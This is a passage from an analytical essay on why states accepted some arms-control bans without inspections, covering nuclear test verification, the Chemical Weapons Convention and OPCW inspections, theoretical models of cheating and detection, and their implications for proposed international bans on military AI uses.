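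The physicist Albert Latter calculated that a state could shrink the seismic signal of a nuclear test as much as 300 times by exploding the bomb inside a very large underground cavity. The surrounding rock would spring back instead of cracking, so much less energy would escape as seismic waves. Experiments with ordinary explosives supported the theory of this technique, called decoupling, but suggested a smaller reduction. Nobody had shown that a government could dig such a cavity easily, let alone in secret. In 1962, American engineers planned to prepare a cavity for a 100-ton explosion in a year, for $3.2 million. By 1965, they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it.

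Seismologists could misjudge the location of even an open test. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device about 350 metres down in salt in New Mexico. Seismologists' estimates put the explosion in the wrong place and about 130 kilometres down, where only an earthquake could occur. Under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed, inspectors could not have visited the site.

### Three inspections or seven

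The United States first wanted instrument readings to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each one. By 1961 the two sides were bargaining over an annual quota of inspections on Soviet territory.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

After the Cuban missile crisis, a misunderstanding brought the United States and the Soviet Union closer to agreement on test-ban inspections. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the number of yearly inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter, and the Soviet side apparently came away believing that Washington would accept two to four. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting what he took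 to be an American offer, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections a year as spying, and the Americans would not go below seven.

Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept; neither came from seismology. American data suggested that 10 to 15 Soviet events of magnitude 4.75 or more would remain unidentified each year. If there were twelve, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random, seven inspections would give them a 58 per cent chance of visiting the right place, and three would give them 25 per cent. Either chance might deter a government that feared exposure. Inspectors could probably do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but a smaller or muffled test might not be on the list at all.

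A compromise of five inspections would not have settled the dispute, because the two governments also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, who would serve on the teams, and which events would justify a visit. Richards and Zavales add that even if Khrushchev had accepted a number the United States proposed, Kennedy probably would have lacked the Senate votes for a comprehensive ban.

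### The partial treaty of 1963

The solution was to leave underground tests out of the ban. Eisenhower had suggested this in 1959, and the United States and Britain presented a draft in August 1962, but the Soviet Union rejected it. In May 1963, according to the IAEA, 34 American senators proposed a resolution in favour of a partial ban. Khrushchev accepted the idea in a speech on 2 July. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, he withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators finished within ten days.

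The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows them underground unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. It has no inspections or monitoring body, because the United States and the Soviet Union thought they could detect violations in the three banned environments well enough with their own instruments.

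In June 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that a comprehensive test ban had to allow tests too small to detect and identify, and had to provide adequate on-site verification. In their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they agreed that a ban excluding underground tests no longer needed on-site inspection. But they thought the Soviet Union could still evade American instruments with occasional tests of up to 20 kilotons high above remote parts of the southern hemisphere, kiloton-sized tests under water, and now and then a very large test in space. They called the partial ban "militarily disadvantageous" and thought only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it.

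The Chiefs eventually supported the treaty in return for promises that the government would continue an extensive underground test programme, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improve its monitoring. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that Kennedy had won their support "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963.

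Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. The parties also did not fully comply with it. The National Security Archive (2013) describes documents showing that American and Soviet underground tests sometimes released radioactive gas and particles that crossed borders. The two governments avoided publicly criticizing each other over these releases.

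### Chemical weapons after 1971

By 1971 Britain and both superpowers had agreed to leave chemical weapons, the harder case, for later. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promised in Article IX to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, but they did not finish for two decades.

The National Defense University attributes the delay to the fact that chemical weapons were more widespread than biological ones and had a place in war plans. Nerve agents can kill within minutes, and even the threat of them forces soldiers to fight in masks and heavy suits. Russia later declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States nearly 28,000. A government that destroyed its stock while an enemy hid one might have been at a disadvantage at the start of a war.

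Checking a ban would also have meant entering civilian factories. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Trapp (2019), who was a technical adviser in the negotiations, notes in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that inspectors cannot account for industrial chemicals as strictly as for nuclear material, and have to rely mostly on risk-based spot checks.

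In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty under which inspectors could visit suspicious sites at short notice and the host state could not refuse. In August 1987, under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union dropped its old objection and accepted such mandatory inspections. The United States then began to worry about its own secret sites, including many unrelated to chemical weapons, and in 1991 it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a weaker version of the inspections. Bush, by then president, had already dropped another American position in May 1991, the demand to keep a small chemical stockpile until every state with such weapons joined. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997.

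### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires parties to destroy any they have. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), is based in The Hague. The treaty provides for three kinds of visit.

| Inspection | Purpose |
|---|---|
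| Routine | Check declared weapons, their destruction, former weapons factories and some civilian chemical plants |
| Challenge | Investigate a suspected breach at any site another party names, whether or not its owner has declared it |
| Investigation of alleged use | Establish whether someone has used chemical weapons and, if possible, where they came from |

Routine inspection has worked well for the weapons that governments declared. Russia and the United States missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles, and the other parties responded with extra reports and visits instead of changing the treaty. The United States finished in 2023. In its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government credits the OPCW with overseeing the destruction of every declared stockpile.

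Negotiators designed the challenge inspection for weapons that a government had not declared. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote to stop it within twelve hours. The host must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, though it may cover equipment or papers unrelated to chemical weapons. Under the 1996 comprehensive test ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs the votes of 30 of 51 council members (Carnegie Endowment 2009).

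No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the CWC's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but did not ask for one. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia, ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to help identify the poison.

When doubts arose about Syria's declaration in 2014, Trapp writes, governments seem to have feared that formally requesting an inspection carried too much political risk, and a failed inspection could have damaged the procedure. The OPCW's director-general instead set up special teams with Syria's consent, so their work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. A violator that had moved its weapons in time might also welcome inspectors. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a violator can use verification to obtain a "clean bill of health". The accuser would then look foolish and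 might have exposed an intelligence source for nothing.

The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but it becomes less credible the longer no state requests one. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged parties to set a precedent for using challenge inspections.

### Syria and Russia

When Syria joined the CWC in 2013, it declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. But its forces kept using sarin and chlorine. In 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to hold the Syrian air force responsible for attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the inspectorate had formally accused a party of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The parties suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021.

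Inspectors had known since 2014 that Syria's chemical weapons declaration had gaps, but they could not resolve them while Bashar al-Assad was in power. His government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at newly opened sites, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that Syria destroyed 42 unfilled bombs under supervision in August. Of the 26 questions about the original declaration, 19 remain open.

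The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, delivered this autumn, accuses Russia of using Novichok nerve agents in 2018 and 2020 and riot-control agents in Ukraine. Russia denies breaking the treaty. The OPCW also faces late payments, particularly from the United States. Its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned in October 2026 that these might force it to cut core work, including in Syria, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

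### Value, detection and the cost of a missed breach

The clearest difference between these two cases and the bans that governments accepted without inspections is that nuclear testing and chemical weapons had more military value. Donald Kerr, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, called testing "intimately intertwined with the design of nuclear weapon systems". Both superpowers had chemical weapons in their arsenals. Orbital bombs and seabed missiles had few supporters outside the armed forces, and the United States had already given up germ weapons before it negotiated the BWC.

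The harm an undetected breach could do also mattered, though officials disagreed about how large it was. In 1965 the Joint Chiefs argued that secret Soviet tests could change the military balance. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) records that it disagreed that year, on the grounds that undetected tests would normally be too small to matter much. In 1967 Vance made nearly the same argument about hidden orbital bombs, and the Senate accepted it. The argument was less persuasive for underground tests, because a government could apply what it learned from each one to thousands of warheads.

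Detectability explains where negotiators drew the line in 1963, although the partial ban was also easier to accept because the laboratories could continue testing underground. It cannot explain why states banned germ weapons two decades before chemical ones. A germ weapons plant is at least as easy to hide as a nerve agent plant, and the weapons take up less room. If governments had cared only about catching cheats, they would have had as much reason to refuse the biological ban.

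### Was verification a pretext?

This pattern supports the suspicion that officials demanded inspections mainly to protect weapons they wanted to keep. SIPRI noted in 1985 that nobody could tell how far concerns about verification were genuine and how far they were "a convenient device" for preventing agreement.

The Joint Chiefs provide some of the best evidence for the charge. In 1965 they doubted that a few inspections would help much, because an undetected test would give no one a reason to request an inspection. This was technically sound, but it meant that neither seven inspections nor three would have satisfied them. They also thought the military disadvantages of a comprehensive ban outweighed its advantages. In October 1963 they had opposed inspection in orbit, only months after demanding it for underground tests. The chemical talks raise similar doubts, since Washington retreated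 from short-notice inspections after Moscow accepted them.

Better seismology did not end the dispute over verification either. Seismologists found in the 1960s that earthquakes produce surface waves on average more than six times stronger than those from explosions with P-waves of the same size. In 1960 American experts thought that magnitude 4.75 meant an explosion of about 19 kilotons, but later research put the figure at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the main Soviet test site. The instruments could therefore detect much smaller tests than the experts had believed. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963. States did not conclude a comprehensive treaty until 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, after opponents had again argued that nobody could verify it, and it has still not entered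 into force.

Many of the people who asked for inspections did want a treaty. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator to seek the most comprehensive ban he could get. In 1964 McNamara still wanted inspections, but he thought a comprehensive ban would benefit the United States. The early errors in seismology are also understandable, because seismologists had recorded so few underground tests.

In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher offers a better explanation than bad faith. She studied the American test ban debates from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that the dominant assumptions about verification hindered lasting agreement. As Daley summarises her history, instruments can limit the range of reasonable opinion, but they cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Decoupling was a real possibility, and opponents of a ban assumed that decoupling would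 be easy and treated any remaining chance of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret.

*The politics of verification* (1993), an article in *Science & Global Security* that shares Gallagher's title, accuses opponents of a test ban in the 1980s of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then calling those uncertainties a fatal flaw.

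Gallagher's account fits 1963 well. Kennedy needed the support of sceptical senators and the Joint Chiefs, so he could not simply adopt the standard of proof he thought sufficient. The sceptics could block a comprehensive ban without being dishonest if they wanted underground testing enough to treat a small risk of Soviet cheating as unacceptable.

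## Why states accepted some bans without inspections

In 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the US Senate accepted a ban on orbital bombs with far less proof of Soviet compliance than they demanded for a ban on underground tests. The table checks six possible explanations for the difference against five bans that governments accepted without inspections and two that they refused to accept without them. Each entry shows whether the explanation's condition held in that case, as far as officials could judge at the time. An explanation that fitted every case would have "yes" under the five accepted bans and "no" under the two refused ones.

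| Explanation | Gas and germ warfare (1925) | Orbital weapons (1967) | Seabed weapons (1971) | Germ weapons (1972) | Environmental warfare (1977) | Underground tests (refused) | Chemical weapons (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Germs yes, gas no | Mostly | Yes | US yes, USSR no | Mostly | No | No |
| Victim could retaliate in kind | If it had gas | After a delay | After a delay | Not after disarming | No | After a delay | Not after disarming |
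| Breach visible without inspectors | Gas yes, germs doubtful | Large forces only | Large forces only | No | Damage yes, cause doubtful | Large tests only | No |
| Little harm from a hidden breach | Yes for gas | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Washington's view | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Inspections more dangerous than cheating | No | Yes | For the US | For the USSR | No | For the USSR | For the USSR, later also the US |
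| Political gain from signing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable, and most rest on American records because Soviet ones are scarce. No explanation fits every case, but the harm from a hidden breach fits the most, followed by low military value. Governments could expect some political gain from all seven bans, so political gain cannot explain why they accepted five and refused two.

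### Military value and retaliation

The Seabed Treaty is the best evidence that states give up what they do not want. The United States accepted a ban on seabed missile installations, which it had no plans to build, but refused to give up the military uses of the seabed that it valued.

Orbital bombs had few supporters either. Early technical advisers, quoted by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, called satellite bombers "clumsy and ineffective ways of doing a job". According to the State Department's note on the October 1963 meeting, Paul Nitze, then a Pentagon official, admitted that nobody had a clear idea why the United States needed to keep the option of nuclear anti-satellite weapons.

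Gas fits this explanation least well, because it had military value both in 1925, when governments accepted an uninspected ban on using it, and in the 1970s and 1980s, when they refused an uninspected ban on possessing it. The important difference was that the Geneva Protocol let them keep their stocks.

The nuclear test moratorium also shows that states will sometimes give up something valuable without inspections. The U.S. State Department records that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union jointly stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. But the moratorium was not a treaty, and any of the three could end it at short notice, as the Soviet Union did in September 1961.

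One explanation is that states accept an uninspected ban when they can retaliate in kind. The Geneva Protocol is the strongest evidence for this, since it held best between enemies who both had gas. The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest to reconcile with it, because the United States destroyed its germ weapons before the treaty entered into force.

The ability to retaliate by some means doesn't seem to explain why American officials accepted a ban on germ weapons without inspections. They could still threaten a germ attacker with nuclear weapons, but they could have made the same threat against a state that used gas, and they insisted on inspections for chemical weapons.

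### Visible breaches and harmful ones

The partial test ban is the best evidence that governments accept bans without inspections when they can detect violations themselves, because its negotiators limited it roughly to the tests their instruments could detect.

The BWC, which banned germ weapons without inspectors, is the strongest evidence against the idea that states accepted such bans because they could monitor compliance remotely. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Chayes (2006), a former under secretary of the US Air Force, writes that remote instruments were known to be inadequate for detecting biological and chemical weapons. Analysing a laboratory's contents would have required more cooperation than East and West could manage.

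Officials could accept a treaty whose breaches were hard to detect if they thought a missed breach would do little damage. Cyrus Vance's defence of the Outer Space Treaty is the clearest example, and American officials used versions of his argument to defend the treaties on the seabed, germ weapons and environmental warfare.

In the mid-1960s ACDA, the US arms control agency, argued that a comprehensive test ban could be verified without inspections. The Joint Chiefs disagreed, and the argument did not produce a ban. According to a history of the agency from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), the Chiefs did not oppose a "truly effective" ban with adequate verification, but they objected that ACDA was relying on detection methods that did not yet exist. Until those methods existed, they wanted the United States to show no sign of having given up on inspections.

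If ACDA was right about the harm, this explanation implies that there should have been a treaty by the late 1960s. The explanation can be made to fit by counting only the harm feared by people who could block a treaty, but it is then hard to test, because people who want to keep a weapon have a reason to exaggerate the danger of giving it up.

### Inspections that reveal too much

A government may also think that inspectors are more dangerous than cheating. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman built a general theory on this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Arms races are expensive, and states could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement. The usual explanation for why they rarely do so is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman found this incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side look wherever it likes.

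One explanation for why states resist inspections is the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state may try to arm in secret, while another watches and can respond by building up its own forces or going to war. An agreement must give the watching state a good enough chance of detecting a breach to make cheating unattractive, but not so much information that it would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two states cannot make a deal that includes inspections.

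They can still make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, in which the watching state relies on its own spies, satellites and other intelligence. The condition for a closed deal, in slightly simplified notation, is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the expected gain from cheating. λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, G is the value of the new weapon to the cheater, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is what the cheater risks losing. S is the value that the agreement saves the two sides, and the term in brackets is the chance that the breach becomes known, either because the attempt succeeds and the cheater reveals its new weapon, or because the other side detects the attempt first, with probability τ. δ discounts future gains and losses.

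As an invented example, suppose that λ is 0.1 and S is 1, ignoring δ and k. If the weapon would be worth 5 to the cheater, the other side has to detect about 44 per cent of failed attempts. If it would be worth 2, detecting about 11 per cent is enough, and if it would be worth only 1, the agreement needs no monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three historical settings, which they say account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The first was Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which had hidden weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and had reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and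 his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers also limited their large warships by treaty without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, and spies could easily see them in the shipyards. The powers failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. Inspectors might have solved that problem, but Britain did not want foreigners to discover how few military supplies it had. The head of its navy ministry feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

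Cold War negotiations suggest how the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets can change. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the two superpowers agreed to limit missiles in 1972, after satellites had improved. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required inspections, so its negotiators had to limit what inspectors could learn. They arranged for a sensor at a missile factory to show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

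Coe and Vaynman do not use any of the seven bans as a test case in their article, though they briefly discuss the test ban and the chemical talks in an online appendix. They point out that in 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where its military secrets were not at risk, so it did not oppose all inspections on principle.

The orbital ban fits the theory well, because neither superpower was strongly tempted to cheat and both had satellites they wanted to keep secret. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021), a later article by one of the same scholars, argues that states can reach agreements with essentially no monitoring provisions when they can detect violations on their own. How much they need to see depends partly on the size of the weapon and how much harm a missed breach would do.

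The theory is less helpful in explaining why governments banned weapons that hardly anyone wanted. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state would arm if it had no agreement, and they set aside the opposite case because it would require no deal. Seabed missiles and most forms of environmental warfare come close to that case, yet governments negotiated treaties on both.

The theory correctly implies that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) would not hold without inspections, because American intelligence could not see inside Soviet laboratories and the Soviet Union was evidently tempted to cheat. But it does not explain why the United States signed the convention. It also assumes that a state reveals a new weapon once the weapon works, in order to bargain from strength, whereas the Soviet Union kept its germ weapons secret for years.

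Fear of inspectors can explain why a treaty lacks inspections, but governments must have another reason to want the treaty. Underground nuclear testing is the strongest evidence that this fear alone does not lead states to accept a ban. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy, and the result was no ban. The United States also had secrets to protect. According to the LBJ Presidential Library's history, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson did not see how Washington could obtain assurances about peaceful nuclear explosions without revealing the technology of its own devices.

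### Telling weapons from civilian technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes two features that affect how hard a technology is to control. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish its military and civilian versions. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. If they use it everywhere, an inspector looking for one banned item will see many other things.

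Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. Several of them changed over time, which gave 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects for control: early satellites and orbital weapons, long-range missiles from 1970 | Modest prospects: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects: nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology |

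Their best evidence comes from attempts to limit weapons in space. In the 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and a 1966 American intelligence report said it would be "extremely difficult to conceal" a programme to put bombs in orbit. By the late 1970s satellites had many military and commercial uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the proposed ban to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as a civilian vehicle.

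This comparison is useful because the same two governments were negotiating about the same environment, but the technology had changed. Relations had also deteriorated by the 1980s, but the first talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Earlier that year the two sides had signed SALT II, which limited missiles that were easy to identify.

Vaynman and Volpe may exaggerate how easily the United States could have detected an orbital bomb in the 1960s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that officials in 1962 had no way to detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. The two accounts are compatible if a single warhead was easy to hide but a large programme was not.

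The BWC belongs in the group with the worst prospects for agreement, yet governments signed it. Vaynman and Volpe count this as support for their theory because the treaty had serious verification problems. That reading is generous, since they expected technology of this kind to prevent agreement altogether. The theory seems better at identifying when verification will be difficult than at predicting whether governments will sign.

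How easily military and civilian uses can be told apart also helps explain the form that some bans took. A missile launcher on the deep seabed in 1971 would not have looked like a civilian structure, so a ban on placing one there was practical. Rainmaking for farmers and for armies uses the same aircraft and chemicals, and the Environmental Modification Convention prohibits only hostile uses with large effects. The Geneva Protocol also bans use, which is easier to observe than production. Vaynman and Volpe recommend banning use when a technology is hard to control, but acknowledge that states can then respond only after the damage is done.

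Chemical weapons were unusual because armies kept them in specialised units, while industry used related chemicals widely. To protect their trade secrets, companies therefore lobbied to limit inspections.

### The political gain from signing

Arms control is popular, which gives governments a reason to spend years negotiating a ban even on a weapon that few people want. According to an article from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States drafted early disarmament proposals to appeal to public opinion at home and abroad. Officials did not study what would happen if other states accepted the proposals, because they did not expect them to. Although these proposals were not treaties, they show that merely appearing to favour disarmament had value.

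Among the signed treaties, the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) best illustrates why states accepted some bans without inspections. American officials thought they were giving up little, and Henry Kissinger guessed that Soviet leaders might just have needed something to sign at a summit.

The chemical talks are the strongest evidence that political gain is not enough, since they took two decades even though the public had hated gas since the First World War. The comprehensive test ban is weaker evidence, because the partial treaty of 1963 reduced fallout and so satisfied much of the public demand.

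Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies three reasons for supporting a treaty. Some supporters want to reduce armaments and the influence of the people who promote them, some want to limit weapons that make a first strike attractive, and some want to restrict an adversary more than their own country. Maurer finds that successful agreements have usually served more than one of these purposes. The orbital ban could appeal to all three groups because it kept nuclear weapons out of space, prevented surprise attacks from orbit and allowed American spy satellites.

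### When a party cheats

Governments might also accept a weak ban because they do not expect one breach to destroy it. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) rejects the common view that cheating means a treaty has failed. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. It also broke SALT II by developing a new missile and encrypting test data it was supposed to share. Neither agreement collapsed, and the superpowers negotiated new ones before settling the old violations in 1989.

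Egel and Vaynman add that Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead many other states to break the Chemical Weapons Convention. They recommend responding in proportion to the breach, which in most cases would not mean abandoning arms control. A treaty may still be worth keeping if it provides information that would otherwise be hard to get. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, whose observation flights helped the United States respond to Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014.

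That last argument does not apply to most unverified bans, since they provide little or no information. But they too can survive cheating. No country left the BWC after the Soviet programme was exposed, and the Geneva Protocol remained in force after the gas attacks on Ethiopia and Iran. Staying in these treaties was easy for states that did not want the weapons anyway.

Cheating can also help end an agreement. The United States accused Russia of breaking the Open Skies Treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and withdrew from both. Chayes observes that the superpowers rarely violated the "shallow commitments" in their Cold War agreements. They may have complied partly because the commitments were shallow.

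### A simple model

A short calculation shows how the chance and cost of cheating affect the value of an unverified ban. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not estimate the value of any real treaty. A state gains from the ban if:

(1 − q)v > q(1 − d)L

Here q is the chance that the other side cheats, d is the chance of detecting a breach in time, v is the value of mutual restraint, and L is the loss from a hidden breach, compared with having no treaty. If the state detects a breach in time, both sides return to having no treaty, which counts as zero. The value of the ban is the left side minus the right.

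| q | d | L | Value of the ban (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 | −2.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.45 |

When the loss from a hidden breach (L) is 2, the ban is worth having even if the state could never detect cheating. When L is 20, the ban is worth having only if the state can detect more than about 88 per cent of breaches in time. Vance in effect argued that L was small for orbital bombs, and the Joint Chiefs thought it was large for underground tests. The last row shows that a ban on a dangerous weapon can still be worthwhile if the other side is unlikely to cheat.

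Low military value makes a ban without inspections easier to accept mainly because it makes cheating less likely. It also reduces the harm from a hidden breach (L), but it reduces the value of the other side's restraint (v) too. Halving both halves the value of the ban without changing whether that value is positive.

The model also suggests why the United States could accept the BWC. Nixon had already given up the American germ weapons, so a secret Soviet programme would have been nearly as dangerous without the convention as with it. Relying on the convention therefore added little risk, even though the Soviet weapons were a serious threat.

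Governments can also reduce L by keeping up their own research, so that they need less time to catch up if another state breaks the treaty. The United States did this for orbital weapons, and the Joint Chiefs made it a condition of supporting the partial test ban.

The model treats the chance of cheating and the chance of detection as independent, although a state that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. It compares an unverified ban only with having no treaty, so it cannot show whether the benefits of inspections would outweigh the risk of exposing secrets. It also leaves out political gains, false alarms, and the state's own temptation to cheat.

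It also treats detected breaches too simply. It assumes that the victim responds in time, but Iraq continued to use gas after UN experts had confirmed the attacks. The examples in Egel and Vaynman, however, suggest that a treaty may keep some of its value after a breach.

### The limits of seven cases

Seven cases are too few to separate six explanations. Low military value and little harm from a hidden breach usually occur together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The cases also influenced one another, because the same two governments negotiated most of the treaties, often through the same officials, who reused arguments that had worked before.

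The choice of cases also matters, because five of the seven are treaties that governments signed. A fuller study would include more of the bans that they rejected. The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons would further support the idea that civilian uses make a ban harder. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 would weaken the case for low military value as an explanation, because the great powers prized their battleships and still agreed to limit them without inspectors. However, Maurer notes that Germany and Japan sought an advantage by cheating on their commitments.

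## What the record implies for AI bans that cannot be verified

No treaty in force in late 2026 prohibits a military use of artificial intelligence or the development of any kind of AI system. A common explanation, that nobody could check compliance because a government can copy, hide or alter software, is not sufficient by itself. Governments banned nuclear bombs in orbit in 1967, when nobody could be sure of finding a single one, and germ weapons in 1972, when nobody could check for them.

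### The argument and its critics

Recent work on arms control supports parts of this argument. A comparison from Uppsala University (2026) scores treaties by how intensively they are verified. The Seabed Treaty scores 13.82 and the BWC 18.82, against 58.69 for START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The comparison finds that the politics of each negotiation explain the outlying scores better than the danger of the weapons does. A paper from the Aerospace Corporation (2024), an American research centre, warns against using verification problems as a "convenient excuse" to give up on arms control in space.

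Applied to AI, the argument is that governments refuse a ban because they want the technology, and that verification is at most a secondary obstacle. Two of President Trump's objections to AI rules support this, since neither is about cheating. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as accepting "reasonable" rules in November, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

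Researchers who work on verification argue that international AI agreements need it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that agreements on such a high-stakes technology "must be backed by verification mechanisms". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, explain that a state that held back alone could fall behind a rival that cheated. They add that governments frightened by a disaster on the scale of the September 2001 attacks might still cooperate only if they could check on each other.

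The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Cold War treaties show that states can agree to a ban they cannot verify, but not that the lack of verification is harmless when a weapon is valuable and a hidden breach could do great damage. The United States objected to an uninspected ban on underground tests for that reason. Each proposed AI ban must therefore be assessed separately, and the table gives a judgement on four of them.

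| Proposed ban | Value of the activity | Would a breach show? | Cost of a hidden breach | Would retaliation deter it? | Nearest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Low | No | Possibly catastrophic, for the violator too | Hardly | Orbital weapons |
| AI-enabled attacks on civilian infrastructure | High | Damage yes, attacker and use of AI doubtful | Serious but rarely decisive | Sometimes | Environmental warfare |
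| Weapons that attack without human control | High | Attack yes, lack of human control doubtful | Large if a whole fleet switches over | Between well-armed states | Chemical weapons |
| Development of superintelligent or self-improving systems | Very high | Large training runs, perhaps | Possibly decisive | Perhaps too late | Underground tests |

### AI control of nuclear launch

According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, President Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a political statement with no means of verifying compliance. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. More than 110 states voted for it, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

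The American position is less contradictory than it looks. The 2024 statement covered only the final decision, which no president wants to hand to a machine. The resolution covered command systems more generally, where armed forces see a use for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme that uses AI to sort incoming information for commanders and is meant to connect with nuclear command and control.

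A breach would be very hard to detect. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, describes how Soviet planners considered a system that would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack killed the leadership. They rejected full automation and instead built Perimeter, which left the last step to officers in a bunker. Perimeter went into service in 1985, and the outside world learned of it only after the Cold War. If American intelligence could miss the whole system, it would be unlikely to notice that software had replaced the officers.

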